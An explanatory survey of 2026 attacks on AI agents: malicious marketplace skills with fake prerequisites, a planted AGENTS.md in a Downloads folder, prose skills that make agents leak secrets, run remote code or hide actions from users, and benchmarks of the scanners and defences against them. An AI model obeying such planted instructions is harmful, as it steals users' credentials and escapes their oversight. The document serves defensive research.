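Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most plans from 14 August 2026. Twelve days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in that mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs. An outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found a success rate of zero for the same model and mode across 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

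These results are compatible because the evaluation measured resistance to a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger found an attack that worked. Three successes in five runs give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 15 to 95 percent, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack works, and Rehberger warns that the samples are small. The evaluation's 720 runs give far more precise estimates, but only for the attacks they included.

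Even an exact success rate would be only part of the risk to a user. The chance that an attack succeeds during a given task is

P(success) = P(agent reads the attacker's text) × P(attack succeeds, given that the agent has read it).

In a demonstration, the researcher makes sure that the agent reads the planted text, so the result measures only how often the attack succeeds after that. At an 85 percent success rate, about one in every 12,000 Sentry tasks would end in a successful attack if one task in 10,000 involved a planted report, and about one in 12 would if one task in ten did. Tenet's tests can't distinguish between these cases, and CPO Magazine says it is unclear whether criminals have used agentjacking at all.

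## What has been found in real use

Criminals have used the fetching form of staged attack since at least January 2026, mainly through skills on public marketplaces. A few cases involve registration. Researchers have not reported a confirmed case of an agent writing or assembling the payload itself, though their search methods would probably miss many such attacks.

### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

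In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw harness. They started from skills named in security blogs, company advisories and incident lists. They then looked for other skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted ones from the version history of the repositories that had hosted them. Two researchers read each skill before adding it to the collection.

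In 607 of the 703 skills (86.3 percent), a harmless-looking task required the user or agent to install a fake component first. One skill supposedly connected agents to Google's office software. Its list of prerequisites included instructions for the agent to download and run a helper program from another site. The skill itself contained only the directions for getting the malware.

The malware was mostly conventional, and 247 of the skills targeted cryptocurrency users. The skill format gave attackers a plausible pretext for getting the malware run. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent runs a skill while working on a user's task, so an attacker can pass off reading someone's credentials as setting up a login.

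Twelve skills (1.7 percent) targeted the agent's own instructions and goals. One rewrote the agent's prompt to give it a new purpose, which included spreading to other agents. Another contained a script that added a startup hook, a setting that runs a command whenever a session begins. Every later session then fetched and ran code from the attacker, even if the user never used the skill again. This attack combined registration with fetching, but the attacker didn't have to persuade the agent to write the hook.

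Two accounts published 569 of the skills, or 81 percent. The search method inflates that share somewhat, because each account the researchers found led them to more of its skills.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Many of these skills probably belong to ClawHavoc, a campaign that the security company Koi discovered and named. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign built on fake prerequisites. They posed as wallet trackers, video tools and software updaters. On Macs, the prerequisite was a commercially sold program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit and a Koi researcher validated every finding, which reduces false alarms, but the audit may still have missed some malicious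 skills. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, gives a higher count of 1,184 malicious packages as of 5 February. Antiy searched ClawHub's historical records, which include packages already removed from the marketplace. Twelve accounts had published the malicious packages, and two of those accounts published 1,067 of them, or 90 percent. The concentration in the MalSkillBench collection is therefore not just a product of how the researchers searched. The three counts overlap, so they can't be added together. All three come from the same marketplace, and the fake helper program in Guo and colleagues' Google example has the same name as one in Koi's report.

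Antiy dates the campaign's first malicious skill to 27 January and the start of mass publication to 31 January, when seven accounts released 386. Publishing on ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old.

ClawHub later added automated scanning. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and still found five malicious skills that users could download. Two of them, published on 17 May, reused the ClawHavoc pattern with a new server and a different password stealer. In some of the earlier skills, the prerequisite pointed to an intermediate web page, so the attacker could change the payload without editing the published skill. The DNS record in the 0DIN demonstration served the same purpose.

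It is unclear how many people these skills harmed. Antiy found 60 packages from one uploader still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Levi's *ClawHub supply chain attack* reports about 6,880 downloads for nine malicious skills from a single actor. But a download doesn't show that a person or an agent went on to install the prerequisite.

### Whether the agent or the user fetched the payload

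A fake prerequisite is a staged attack on an agent only if the agent installs it or helps get it installed. The reports disagree on how often that happened. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that treats the prerequisite as legitimate guidance and complies. Unit 42 likewise describes instructions that the agent must carry out before the skill can continue. But Antiy says that the text tricked users into downloading files and copying commands themselves, and that the attack avoided triggering downloads through OpenClaw.

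The wording that Koi reproduces supports Antiy's reading, at least for Macs. The instructions are to visit a page, copy a script and paste it into a terminal window. They sound meant for a person, although an agent with the right tools could also follow them.

Trend Micro, another security company, describes an attack in which the agent reads the skill and tells the user to install a fake required component. The user may trust the request more because it comes from their own assistant. How far the agent cooperates can depend on the model. VPNCentral's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Deploy Atomic macOS Stealer Through Fake Driver Prompts* reports that in Trend Micro's tests, GPT-4o kept reminding the user to install the component, while Claude Opus 4.5 identified the skill as malicious. There is strong evidence that criminals publish skills whose payload is stored elsewhere, but much less evidence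 that agents fetched those payloads without a person's help.

### A search of 98,380 skills

In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues copied 98,380 skills from two registries that index skills on GitHub (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026). They first searched the scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help judge the prose, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran these in a sandbox containing fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. They reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

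That is 0.16 percent of the skills, compared with 12 percent in Koi's first audit. Neither figure is a general rate for agent skills. The two teams searched different marketplaces, and ClawHavoc's mass publication began on the last day of the month in which Liu, Chen and colleagues collected their sample.

The researchers distinguish two types of attacker. "Data Thieves", with 110 skills, have the agent's machine download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials. "Agent Hijackers", with 16 skills, use text that overrides the agent's instructions or safety rules. Eight skills did both and 23 did neither. The Data Thieves' skills resemble the fetching form, but most of them came from one actor, who published 85 skills impersonating well-known brands. The study's figures imply that at least 75 of those 85 are among the 110.

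The study also found that 84.2 percent of vulnerabilities (532 of 632) were in the skills' written instructions and only 8.5 percent were in scripts. Each instance of an attack technique counts as one vulnerability. Instruction files can contain commands as well as prose that manipulates the agent. The researchers class only 209 of the 632 instances as instruction-level techniques, such as overriding the user's instructions, so at least 323 of the 532 were something else, such as a command to download and run a script. The brand impersonator's template accounts for 370 of the 632 instances, so the 84.2 percent figure partly reflects how one actor wrote its skills. The finding is still a good reason for scanners to check a skill's instructions as well as its code.

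A few skills abused the harness's mechanisms. One came with an MCP configuration that connected the agent to the attacker's workspace. Another installed hooks that monitored every tool call and sent the results to outside servers. These are real examples of malicious components that a harness would trust, but the attacker supplied them ready-made, as with the startup hook on ClawHub.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

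In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a coding agent that tried to install a known malicious npm package on a customer's machine. The agent was following an instruction file in the Downloads folder, which it had loaded because its session started there. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

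*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes the file as looking like a long set of engineering guidelines, with the attack in one section near the end. That section told Codex to register a new MCP server in its settings, and the server's entry contained the command to install the package, so registration set up the fetching. Those settings apply to the whole machine, so the entry would also have loaded in later sessions started from other folders. Forever Security ran the file in an isolated virtual machine and reports success in more than 90 percent of attempts, nearly all of which used a harmless program in place of the malware.

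The company says in its headline that attackers are dropping such files into Downloads folders from the web. Its researchers showed that a website can save one there without a click, but they don't know how this one arrived. A website may have planted it, or someone may have downloaded it with other material. According to David, the file used a macOS program to launch the installation, but the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows, so it is unclear how much harm the package would have done on that machine.

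Forever Security also says about half its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, cautions that nobody has independently checked the company's figures and that its report also serves as advertising. Even if the account is accurate, it describes only one file on one machine.

### Why the assembling form may be missing

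None of these investigations reports a confirmed case of an agent writing or assembling a payload from plain-language instructions. The closest examples are attacks that need no malicious code. Liu, Chen and colleagues found an email skill that told the agent to copy every message to the attacker without telling the user. Unit 42 found one that directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, as part of a scheme to profit from a new token. In both cases the agent did the damage with its ordinary tools, but it had nothing to assemble, and a careful reader could have found the harmful instruction in the text.

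MalSkillBench contains attacks split between instructions and a script, in which the agent prepares a file that the script then uses. Neither half has to look fully malicious. The researchers generated these attacks with a language model to fill gaps in the real samples, so they are not evidence of what criminals do.

The searches so far were unlikely to find such attacks, so the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. Guo and colleagues started from skills that someone had already reported. Liu, Chen and colleagues set aside 94,093 skills without running them because they matched no suspicious pattern, and a skill that instructs an agent to write what sounds like a backup script might match none. Forever Security noticed the planted file because it pointed to a package already known to be malicious. That check would have missed a file that told the agent to write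 new code instead.

This can greatly distort a sample. Suppose, as an invented example, that 900 of 1,000 malicious skills use the fetching form and 100 use the assembling form. If researchers find 80 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second, they will collect 720 fetching skills and two assembling ones. The assembling form will then make up 0.3 percent of their sample, compared with 10 percent of all the malicious skills. The same bias affects tests of defences. Guo and colleagues found that one scanner's detection rate was 66 percentage points higher on the real skills alone than on the full benchmark.

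Delayed attacks are also easy to miss. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each candidate skill for at most 60 seconds, then reviewed a tenth of those they had not confirmed as malicious. In that sample, 1.9 percent were real attacks that needed more than one session to work. At that rate, all the unconfirmed candidates would include about 80 malicious skills, in addition to the 157 already confirmed. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained triggers that never fired during the test, and some of those skills may be malicious too.

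Attackers may also have had little need to make the agent build the exploit. Unit 42 found the ClawHavoc pattern still getting past ClawHub's checks in May, more than three months after Koi published it. Someone who can reuse a working template has little reason to depend on a model to write malware correctly. The existing collections can't show how much of the absence of such attacks is due to attackers' choices and how much to the search methods. Researchers could start to find out by giving a random sample of prose-only skills to an agent in a sandbox and examining the code it writes.

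## Tests of content filters

Filters that look for code or known malware miss most attacks written in plain language. Language models that read a whole skill catch far more of them, but in the largest test, the one that caught the most also flagged almost a quarter of popular harmless skills. Running a skill in a test environment before installing it can reduce the false alarms, but this takes a minute or two and many more tokens per skill. All these tests concern skills, so they are weaker evidence about other text that agents read, such as error reports.

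### How filters decide

The simplest filters apply fixed rules. Some rules match text, such as a web address known to host malware. Others match the structure of code. For these, the scanner parses each script into a syntax tree, which shows the functions the script calls and their inputs, and looks for risky calls. Antivirus services similarly check files against signatures of known malware. One of them, Google's VirusTotal, passes each file to many antivirus engines.

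Other filters score text with a classifier that developers train on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, combines several classifiers, including ones for program code, exposed passwords and jailbreak attempts. A classifier can respond to wording that no rule covers, but it may fail on attacks that don't resemble its training examples.

A language model can also act as a filter. It receives the skill's instructions and scripts together, with a question such as "Is this skill malicious?" It can then compare the skill's supposed purpose with the actions in its instructions. A weather skill with instructions to collect passwords fails that comparison even if it contains no code.

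The comparison matters most for attacks made of instructions. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) notes that the operating system never executes the payload in such attacks, because the harm comes from the agent following the text.

### Skills that contain only prose

Liu and colleagues wrote 12 malicious skills that contained no code. Six were meant to make the agent send secrets from the user's machine to an outside server, and six to make it download and run a stranger's code. The researchers combined each skill with 50 ordinary tasks, mostly programming, which gave 600 trials for each combination of harness and model. They ran the agents in isolated containers and used their own server in place of an attacker's. An attack counted as successful only if that server received the targeted secrets or the downloaded code ran without an error.

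The researchers also gave the skills to two scanners, the rule-based SkillScan and LLM Guard. For comparison, they included two older kinds of attack that contain explicit code. When the code was in the skill's documentation, SkillScan caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and LLM Guard caught 99.8 percent. When it was in a separate script, SkillScan caught 62.0 percent and LLM Guard caught 96.0 percent. Neither scanner flagged any of the 12 prose skills.

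The zero detections show that an attacker can evade both scanners, but not how often plain-language attacks in general would. The researchers designed the 12 skills to stay below the scanners' thresholds, and even if the skills had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to 26 percent. Liu and colleagues also report no results for harmless skills, so the high detection rates for explicit code may have come with many false alarms.

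The agents often followed the instructions in the skills. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of trials in which the server received the targeted secrets, and the second is the percentage in which the agent ran the downloaded code.

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0 / 39.7 | 43.7 / 5.3 | 77.7 / 46.7 | 62.1 / 30.6 |
| GLM-5 | 56.7 / 52.3 | 37.7 / 2.7 | 63.0 / 22.7 | 52.4 / 25.9 |
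| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.0 / 67.3 | 42.0 / 64.3 | 38.0 / 61.7 | 36.0 / 64.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that more capable and better-aligned models are more vulnerable, mainly because GPT-5.4 mini leaked secrets most often. But the ranking of the models depends on the attacker's goal, since GPT-5.4 mini ran the downloaded code less than half as often as MiniMax-M2.7, which leaked the fewest secrets.

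The difference in leaks may also have little to do with alignment. In many trials the agent contacted the server but sent only harmless details, such as the name of the machine. With these partial leaks included, the rates are 82.0 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, 76.8 percent for GLM-5 and 84.6 percent for MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax-M2.7 followed the instructions about as often as GPT-5.4 mini, but it was less likely to send the data the attacker wanted. The researchers suggest that it may have misunderstood what the text was asking for, or that its safety training may have kept it from sending the secrets. The study tested only three models and didn't measure how well aligned each one is, so it can't support a general claim about alignment.

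Liu and colleagues credit restrictions in the Claude Code harness with stopping most attempts to run remote code. Those restrictions can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax-M2.7 ran the code in 64.3 percent of trials in the same harness.

In some trials the model refused. The paper reproduces the reasoning from one refusal but doesn't name the model. The model identified the skill as a disguised attempt to make it download and run code from an outside server, called this a classic attack pattern, and stopped before writing anything. A language model could therefore recognise at least one of the skills that got past both scanners. Liu and colleagues propose that a second, isolated model check skills before installation, but they didn't test one.

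### Twelve scanner configurations compared

Guo and colleagues did test scanners that use language models. Their benchmark, MalSkillBench, has 3,944 malicious skills: the 703 real ones from ClawHub, 3,214 that a language model generated, and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. The harmless set is 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The table shows each scanner's recall (the share of malicious skills it catches) and false positive rate. Two of the scanners, from Cisco and from the error-reporting company Sentry, appear both with and without a language model.

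| Scanner | Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Classifiers | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Sentry, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
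| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard | Rules | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 21.5% |

VirusTotal raised only four false alarms but missed nearly four fifths of the malicious skills, although it did much better on the real ones alone. Sentry's full mode missed 64 malicious skills and flagged 937 harmless ones. Skill Security Scan flagged harmless skills more than twice as often as malicious ones, so reversing its verdicts would have made them more accurate. The SkillScan in this table appears to be a different tool from the one Liu and colleagues tested.

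Adding a language model raised Sentry's recall by 70 percentage points and Cisco's by 57. It also raised their false positive rates, by 10 points for Sentry and 27 for Cisco.

LLM Guard flagged 30.4 percent of the popular harmless skills in this test, so its earlier near-perfect score on attacks with explicit code may partly reflect a tendency to flag any skill that contains code.

### Plain-language and split attacks

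Among the generated skills, 1,300 carry the attack entirely in their written instructions. Another 568 split it between the instructions and a script. Guo and colleagues give separate recall figures for four configurations:

| Scanner | Plain-language attacks | Split attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco, with language model | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 74.8% | 99.1% |
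| Cisco, rules only | 18.7% | 72.0% |

Split attacks were easier to catch than purely verbal ones, probably because the scanner has a script to examine. Even Cisco's rules caught most of the split attacks.

According to the paper's abstract, the best scanner reaches 98.4 percent recall on attacks carried by code but "collapses" on attacks carried by instructions. The detailed results contradict this. Sentry's full mode reached 98.4 percent recall on the entire malicious set and caught more than 91 percent of the skills in every category of harmful behaviour. Other scanners did much worse in some categories. On skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers, AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8 percent and the language-model version of Cisco's scanner caught 32.1 percent.

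Most of the 1,300 plain-language skills differ from those that Liu and colleagues wrote. 940 are meant to change the agent's role, rules or answers, and only 360 have goals such as stealing data or running code. Sentry's full mode missed about 31 plain-language skills in total, so even if all of them were among the 360, it would have caught 91 percent of that group.

An attacker who designs a skill to evade this scanner might do much better, because nobody designed the benchmark's skills to do that. The selection process may also have favoured attacks that are easy to recognise. Guo and colleagues tested each generated skill on an agent. For plain-language attacks, they kept both the skills that the agent obeyed and those that it detected and refused. A skill that one model refuses is presumably easier for another model to flag.

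Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools built for other purposes, such as finding malicious software packages or detecting prompt injection. None was useful on its own. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, raised six false alarms but caught only 12.9 percent of the malicious skills. DataSentinel, a classifier for prompt injection, caught 99.7 percent of them but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

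Combining the tools in pairs didn't solve the problem. If an alarm from either tool was enough, the pairs with the highest recall flagged nearly every harmless skill. If both tools had to raise an alarm, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught at most 5 percent of attacks. The researchers' explanation is that one kind of tool looks for suspicious packages and the other for suspicious prompts, but a skill may be malicious only because its instructions and code don't fit its advertised task.

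### Where the false alarms come from

Many harmless skills install helper programs, run commands or ask for passwords and access keys because their tasks require it. A language model that treats these actions as warning signs will flag them too. *SkillSecurer* (2026), which describes a scanner for prompt-injection weaknesses, reports 87 flags on 130 skills that were probably harmless. The flags often concerned choices that looked risky in isolation but made sense in the skill's intended workflow.

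False positive rates also depend heavily on which harmless skills are in the test. In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) evaluated Skill Vetter, a set of instructions for a language model to inspect a skill package. In the OpenClaw harness, it caught 98.7 percent of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and flagged 3.9 percent of the harmless ones. On another collection, SkillTrustBench, it caught 97.5 percent of the malicious skills but flagged 49.5 percent of the harmless ones. A company that relied on the first test could get far more false alarms in use than it expected.

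The question put to the model matters as well. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined instructions that weaken a user's oversight of an agent. It measured performance by the F1 score, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best configuration of two commercial vendors' scanners scored 0.36. GPT-5.4, the model those scanners use for language analysis, scored 0.65 when the researchers asked it specifically about oversight instead of whether the skill was malicious. The scanners therefore did poorly partly because of how they used the model. However, a defender has to know what to look for before asking such a specific question.

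### Running the skill before installation

SkillSentry, a scanner built by Li and colleagues, runs a skill to observe what an agent does with it, which a filter that only reads the skill can't do. It first identifies from the skill's description which files, services and actions the advertised task needs. It then searches the package for signs of behaviour beyond those needs and designs a test for each sign it finds.

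Each test runs the same task four times. Two runs use an ordinary environment, one with the skill and one without. The other two repeat this with a decoy added, such as a fake password file. SkillSentry counts an action against the skill only if the agent completes it, does so only when the skill is present, and doesn't need it for the advertised task.

One skill's documentation said that it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter relied on this statement and passed the skill. SkillSentry put decoy files in the relevant folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the skill was present.

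On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry caught 96.1 percent of harmful skills and flagged 4.2 percent of harmless ones. On MalSkillBench, the figures were 94.7 and 2.3 percent. Skill Vetter had a slightly higher F1 score than SkillSentry on MalSkillBench (0.974 compared with 0.964), so running the skills brought no overall gain there.

SkillSentry's advantage was much clearer on disguised skills. Li and colleagues tested four published ways of changing a harmful skill's appearance while keeping its effect. SkillSentry's recall was 98.4, 100, 100 and 76 percent, while Skill Vetter's recall in OpenClaw was 2.8, 22, 0 and 0 percent. A scanner can therefore do very well on a standard benchmark and still miss almost all harmful skills once attackers disguise them. Some of SkillSentry's robustness came with false alarms, which reached 18 percent in one of the four tests.

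It also took about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens per skill on a sample from SkillTrustBench, compared with 22 seconds and about 3,100 tokens for Skill Vetter. The longer time and higher token use may be acceptable for a marketplace that checks each new skill once, but less so for a user who wants to try a dozen skills in an afternoon.

Running a skill isn't enough without a good idea of what to look for. When Li and colleagues removed the step in which SkillSentry reads the package, recall fell to 8 percent on SkillTrustBench and 4 percent on MalSkillBench. These percentages fit samples of 25 harmful skills, so SkillSentry probably caught two on the first benchmark and one on the second. The samples are small, but the drop is too large to be chance. SkillSentry therefore depends on a language model noticing something suspicious in the text, and a skill whose text hides its purpose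 well might never be given the right test.

The result may also depend on which agent runs the test. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, GLM-5 in Claude Code ran the downloaded code in only 2.7 percent of trials, while MiniMax-M2.7 in the same harness ran it in most. A marketplace that tested these skills once with GLM-5 would usually see no remote code run, and could approve a skill whose attack succeeds on a customer's different agent.

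A test run before installation can also miss attacks that fetch their payload from the attacker's server, because the attacker can change the payload after the test.

### Tracing data through text and code

A scanner can avoid the problem of a changing payload by looking for the route the payload would take. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCS, a scanner that does this without running the skill. A language model translates the written instructions into simple program statements, using a fixed list of operations such as reading a file or sending data. SCS joins these statements to the skill's scripts in a single graph that shows where each piece of data comes from and where it goes.

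SCS then attaches three properties to each piece of data v:

σ(v) = ⟨T, S, C⟩

T measures how untrustworthy the source is, from 0 to 3. S measures how sensitive the data is, from 0 for public to 4 for highly secret. C is the set of operations that produced the data. When an operation combines data from two sources, the result gets

σ₁ ⊔ σ₂ = ⟨max(T₁, T₂), max(S₁, S₂), C₁ ∪ C₂⟩,

so it is as untrustworthy and as sensitive as the worse of its two sources. Fixed rules decide when to raise an alarm. One applies when data with a sensitivity of at least 3 reaches an operation that sends it over the network.

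Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a real skill for editing presentations. Its instructions require the agent to run a backup script on the finished file, and the script uploads the file to an outside server. A backup step looks routine, and many harmless scripts upload files. The graph connects the backup instruction to the script's upload and shows the user's document leaving the machine.

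Other rules cover untrusted data that reaches a risky operation. In principle, SCS can use them to flag a skill that downloads text and runs it, whatever the text contains. The loader in the 0DIN demonstration worked this way, but to flag it, SCS would have to recognise a DNS lookup as a source of outside data.

The researchers tested SCS on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills with five language models. Average recall was 95.2 percent, and the reported accuracy implies a false positive rate of 24 percent. SCS caught more malicious skills with GPT-5.4 than with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95.7 percent versus 89.7 percent), but it also flagged more harmless ones (29 percent versus 12 percent).

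AI-Infra-Guard did about as well as SCS when both used Sonnet 4.6. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, however, AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell to 61.5 percent, while SCS's was 95.7 percent. The main benefits of SCS in this test were that it depended less on a particular model and used about a quarter as many tokens on average.

Zhao and colleagues then scanned 66,157 skills from ClawHub. SCS flagged 2,473. The researchers ran the flagged skills, reviewed the evidence by hand, and confirmed 627, about a quarter, as malicious. Two publishers accounted for 88 percent of the confirmed skills, so many of those skills were probably similar.

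At the benchmark's false positive rate of 24 percent, this scan would have produced nearly 16,000 false alarms. It produced 1,846 unconfirmed alarms, or 2.8 percent of the skills not confirmed as malicious. The benchmark's harmless set included many of the most installed skills on ClawHub, which may use more powerful operations than the average skill. The same bias could make the false positive rates in MalSkillBench higher than they would be across a whole marketplace. Users would still notice the false alarms, since they are most likely to install popular skills.

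Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that SCS can miss data or code that is created only when the agent runs. SCS also depends on translating the instructions accurately. In a check of 400 instruction steps from randomly chosen ClawHub skills, the five models translated between 92.5 and 94.5 percent correctly. Most of those steps were presumably written to be understood, and instructions meant to hide their purpose could be harder to translate. The 12 prose skills by Liu and colleagues would directly test this weakness, but neither the SCS nor the SkillSentry evaluation included them.

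## One benchmark that compares several kinds of defence

Most tests cover one kind of defence at a time, so their results are hard to compare. Tan and colleagues built the ClawTrojan benchmark to test several kinds against the same staged attacks. Four of the five existing defences they adapted barely reduced the attacks' success rate. Their own defence, DASGuard, reduced it from 95.5 to 15.8 percent by tracking where text came from, though they also designed the attacks.

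### The attacks and the simulated workspace

ClawTrojan's 339 attacks and 23 harmless or borderline controls are all synthetic and are split roughly equally among coding, research, office work and general assistance. Each attack or control is a series of steps, and each step is a short stretch of work that begins with a user request. Of the 1,672 steps, 919 are attack steps, which contain a hidden instruction, and 92 belong to the controls. The rest provide context for the attacks. The hidden instruction can be in a tool result, a downloaded file, the agent's memory or some combination of these.

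A mild example is the release-report attack, in which a project note requires a diagnostic section in every report and a later settings file fills that section with private notes. Other attacks lead the agent to falsify a document, change the result of the user's task, or act outside the workspace, such as by sending a message. None of the attacks leads the agent to run malware, so the benchmark is better evidence about the registration form of staged attack than about attacks in which the agent fetches or writes harmful code.

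The simulated workspace follows the layout of OpenClaw. Each step has its own full copy of the workspace, including the earlier conversation, instruction files, memory, skills and project files. Tool results are fake, and outgoing messages go into a local file. The copies are made in advance, so a later step can start with the attacker's text already in place even if a defence blocked the step that would have put it there. This gives every defence the same starting point, but a defence apparently gets no credit at later steps for having kept the text out.

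Tan and colleagues ran each attack on GPT-5.4 without a defence and repaired the ones that failed. They then ran a shorter check with GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The high success rate on undefended GPT-5.4 therefore partly reflects how they built the benchmark. But that can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which played no part in these checks, followed the attacker in 88.0 percent of attack steps. The rate for GLM-5.1 was 90.1 percent.

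### How the benchmark measures success

A language model, GPT-5.4 in the main runs, judges each attack step. It receives the user's request, a record of the agent's actions, the changes to the workspace and a description of what a successful attack would produce. It labels the step compromised, partial, safe or invalid. Invalid steps, in which a tool or model failed, don't count. A partial verdict means the defence stopped the main harmful action but unsafe text remained.

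Only compromised steps count as successes for the attacker. This may overstate how well a defence works against registration attacks, since leftover text could take effect in a later session.

Suppose that attack i has mᵢ attack steps, of which cᵢ are compromised. The two main measures are

step success = Σcᵢ / Σmᵢ

full-chain success = (number of attacks with cᵢ = mᵢ) / (number of attacks).

A third measure, average penetration, is the average share of its chain that an attack gets through. If an attack has three steps and only the first two succeed, it counts as two successes out of three for step success, a failure for full-chain success, and two thirds for average penetration.

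Full-chain success is the strictest of these measures for the attacker, but a low rate doesn't guarantee that a defence prevented the harm. In the release-report attack, a defence might block an early step but still let the agent copy the private text in the last one, and the full-chain measure would count this as a failed attack. ClawTrojan marks the last intervention point in each attack. A success rate for those steps alone would be more informative, but the published measures don't include one.

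### The results

Each defence in the table ran once with GPT-5.4 as the agent. The false positive rate covers the control steps, and the other figures cover the attacks.

| Defence | Method | Step success | Full-chain success | Average penetration | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 92.2% | 1.1% |
| ClawKeeper, adapted | Security plugin for OpenClaw | 94.3% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 2.2% |
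| StruQ | Prompt template that separates instructions from data | 93.8% | 85.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| MELON | Rerun to test whether outside text is driving an action | 92.6% | 83.8% | 87.5% | 2.2% |
| PromptShield-1B | Small classifier for injected text | 91.2% | 81.4% | 85.9% | 8.7% |
| PromptShield-8B | Larger classifier for injected text | 88.7% | 77.9% | 82.7% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL, adapted | Limits on data flow and tool use | 74.3% | 52.5% | 62.3% | 5.4% |
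| DASGuard | Source tracking and removal of planted instructions | 15.8% | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.0% |

The difference between ClawKeeper and no defence is 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The larger PromptShield classifier did somewhat better, but its rate of 88.7 percent is still close to the undefended rate. These defences mostly examine the current prompt or the next action, and Tan and colleagues argue that they fail to track text planted earlier.

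CaMeL stopped more attacks, but its effectiveness varied greatly with the attacker's goal. Attack steps succeeded against it 63.6 percent of the time when the goal was to falsify documents and 90.2 percent when it was to disclose private information. DASGuard was weaker against falsified documents, where 29.0 percent of steps succeeded, than against disclosures, where 12.2 percent did. Overall, about 145 of the 919 attack steps succeeded against DASGuard, and 20 of the 339 attacks succeeded at every step.

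### Whether the existing defences got a fair test

Tan and colleagues had to adapt some defences to their workspace, and an adaptation may perform worse than the original. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system stopped 85 to 90 percent of attacks in each of seven categories. The test had 20 cases per category, used GLM-5 as the agent's model and relied on two human annotators. The full system has three layers: written security rules, a plugin and the Watcher, a separate agent that monitors the first one. Tan and colleagues adapted the plugin layer for ClawTrojan, but Liu, Li and colleagues consider the Watcher the strongest layer.

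Another team's test of the Watcher suggests that the missing layer explains only part of the gap. *ZoneClaw* adapted the Watcher for attacks that pass through an agent's saved memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacks succeeded in 97 of 120 trials with no defence, 97 with MELON and 82 with the Watcher. These results support the low ranking of both defences on ClawTrojan, but this team was also comparing other defences with its own, which allowed none of the attacks.

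There is more reason to doubt the result for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a test in which researchers connected CaMeL's released code to AgentDojo, the older benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 31.0 percent of its tasks under attack and 29.9 percent without one. On ClawTrojan, the adapted CaMeL preserved 94.6 percent of harmless steps and let through most attack steps. The benchmarks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the adaptation may have been much more permissive than the original. If so, 74.3 percent is a poor estimate of how well CaMeL's limits work at their strictest.

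### The contrast with older benchmarks

Tan and colleagues tested undefended GPT-5.4 on 949 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo and 240 cases from InjecAgent, and it scored zero on both. The model completed 87.6 percent of the AgentDojo tasks while under attack, so it wasn't simply failing to act. GLM-5.1 also scored zero on AgentDojo, but this is weak evidence that it resists attacks because it completed only 7.6 percent of the tasks.

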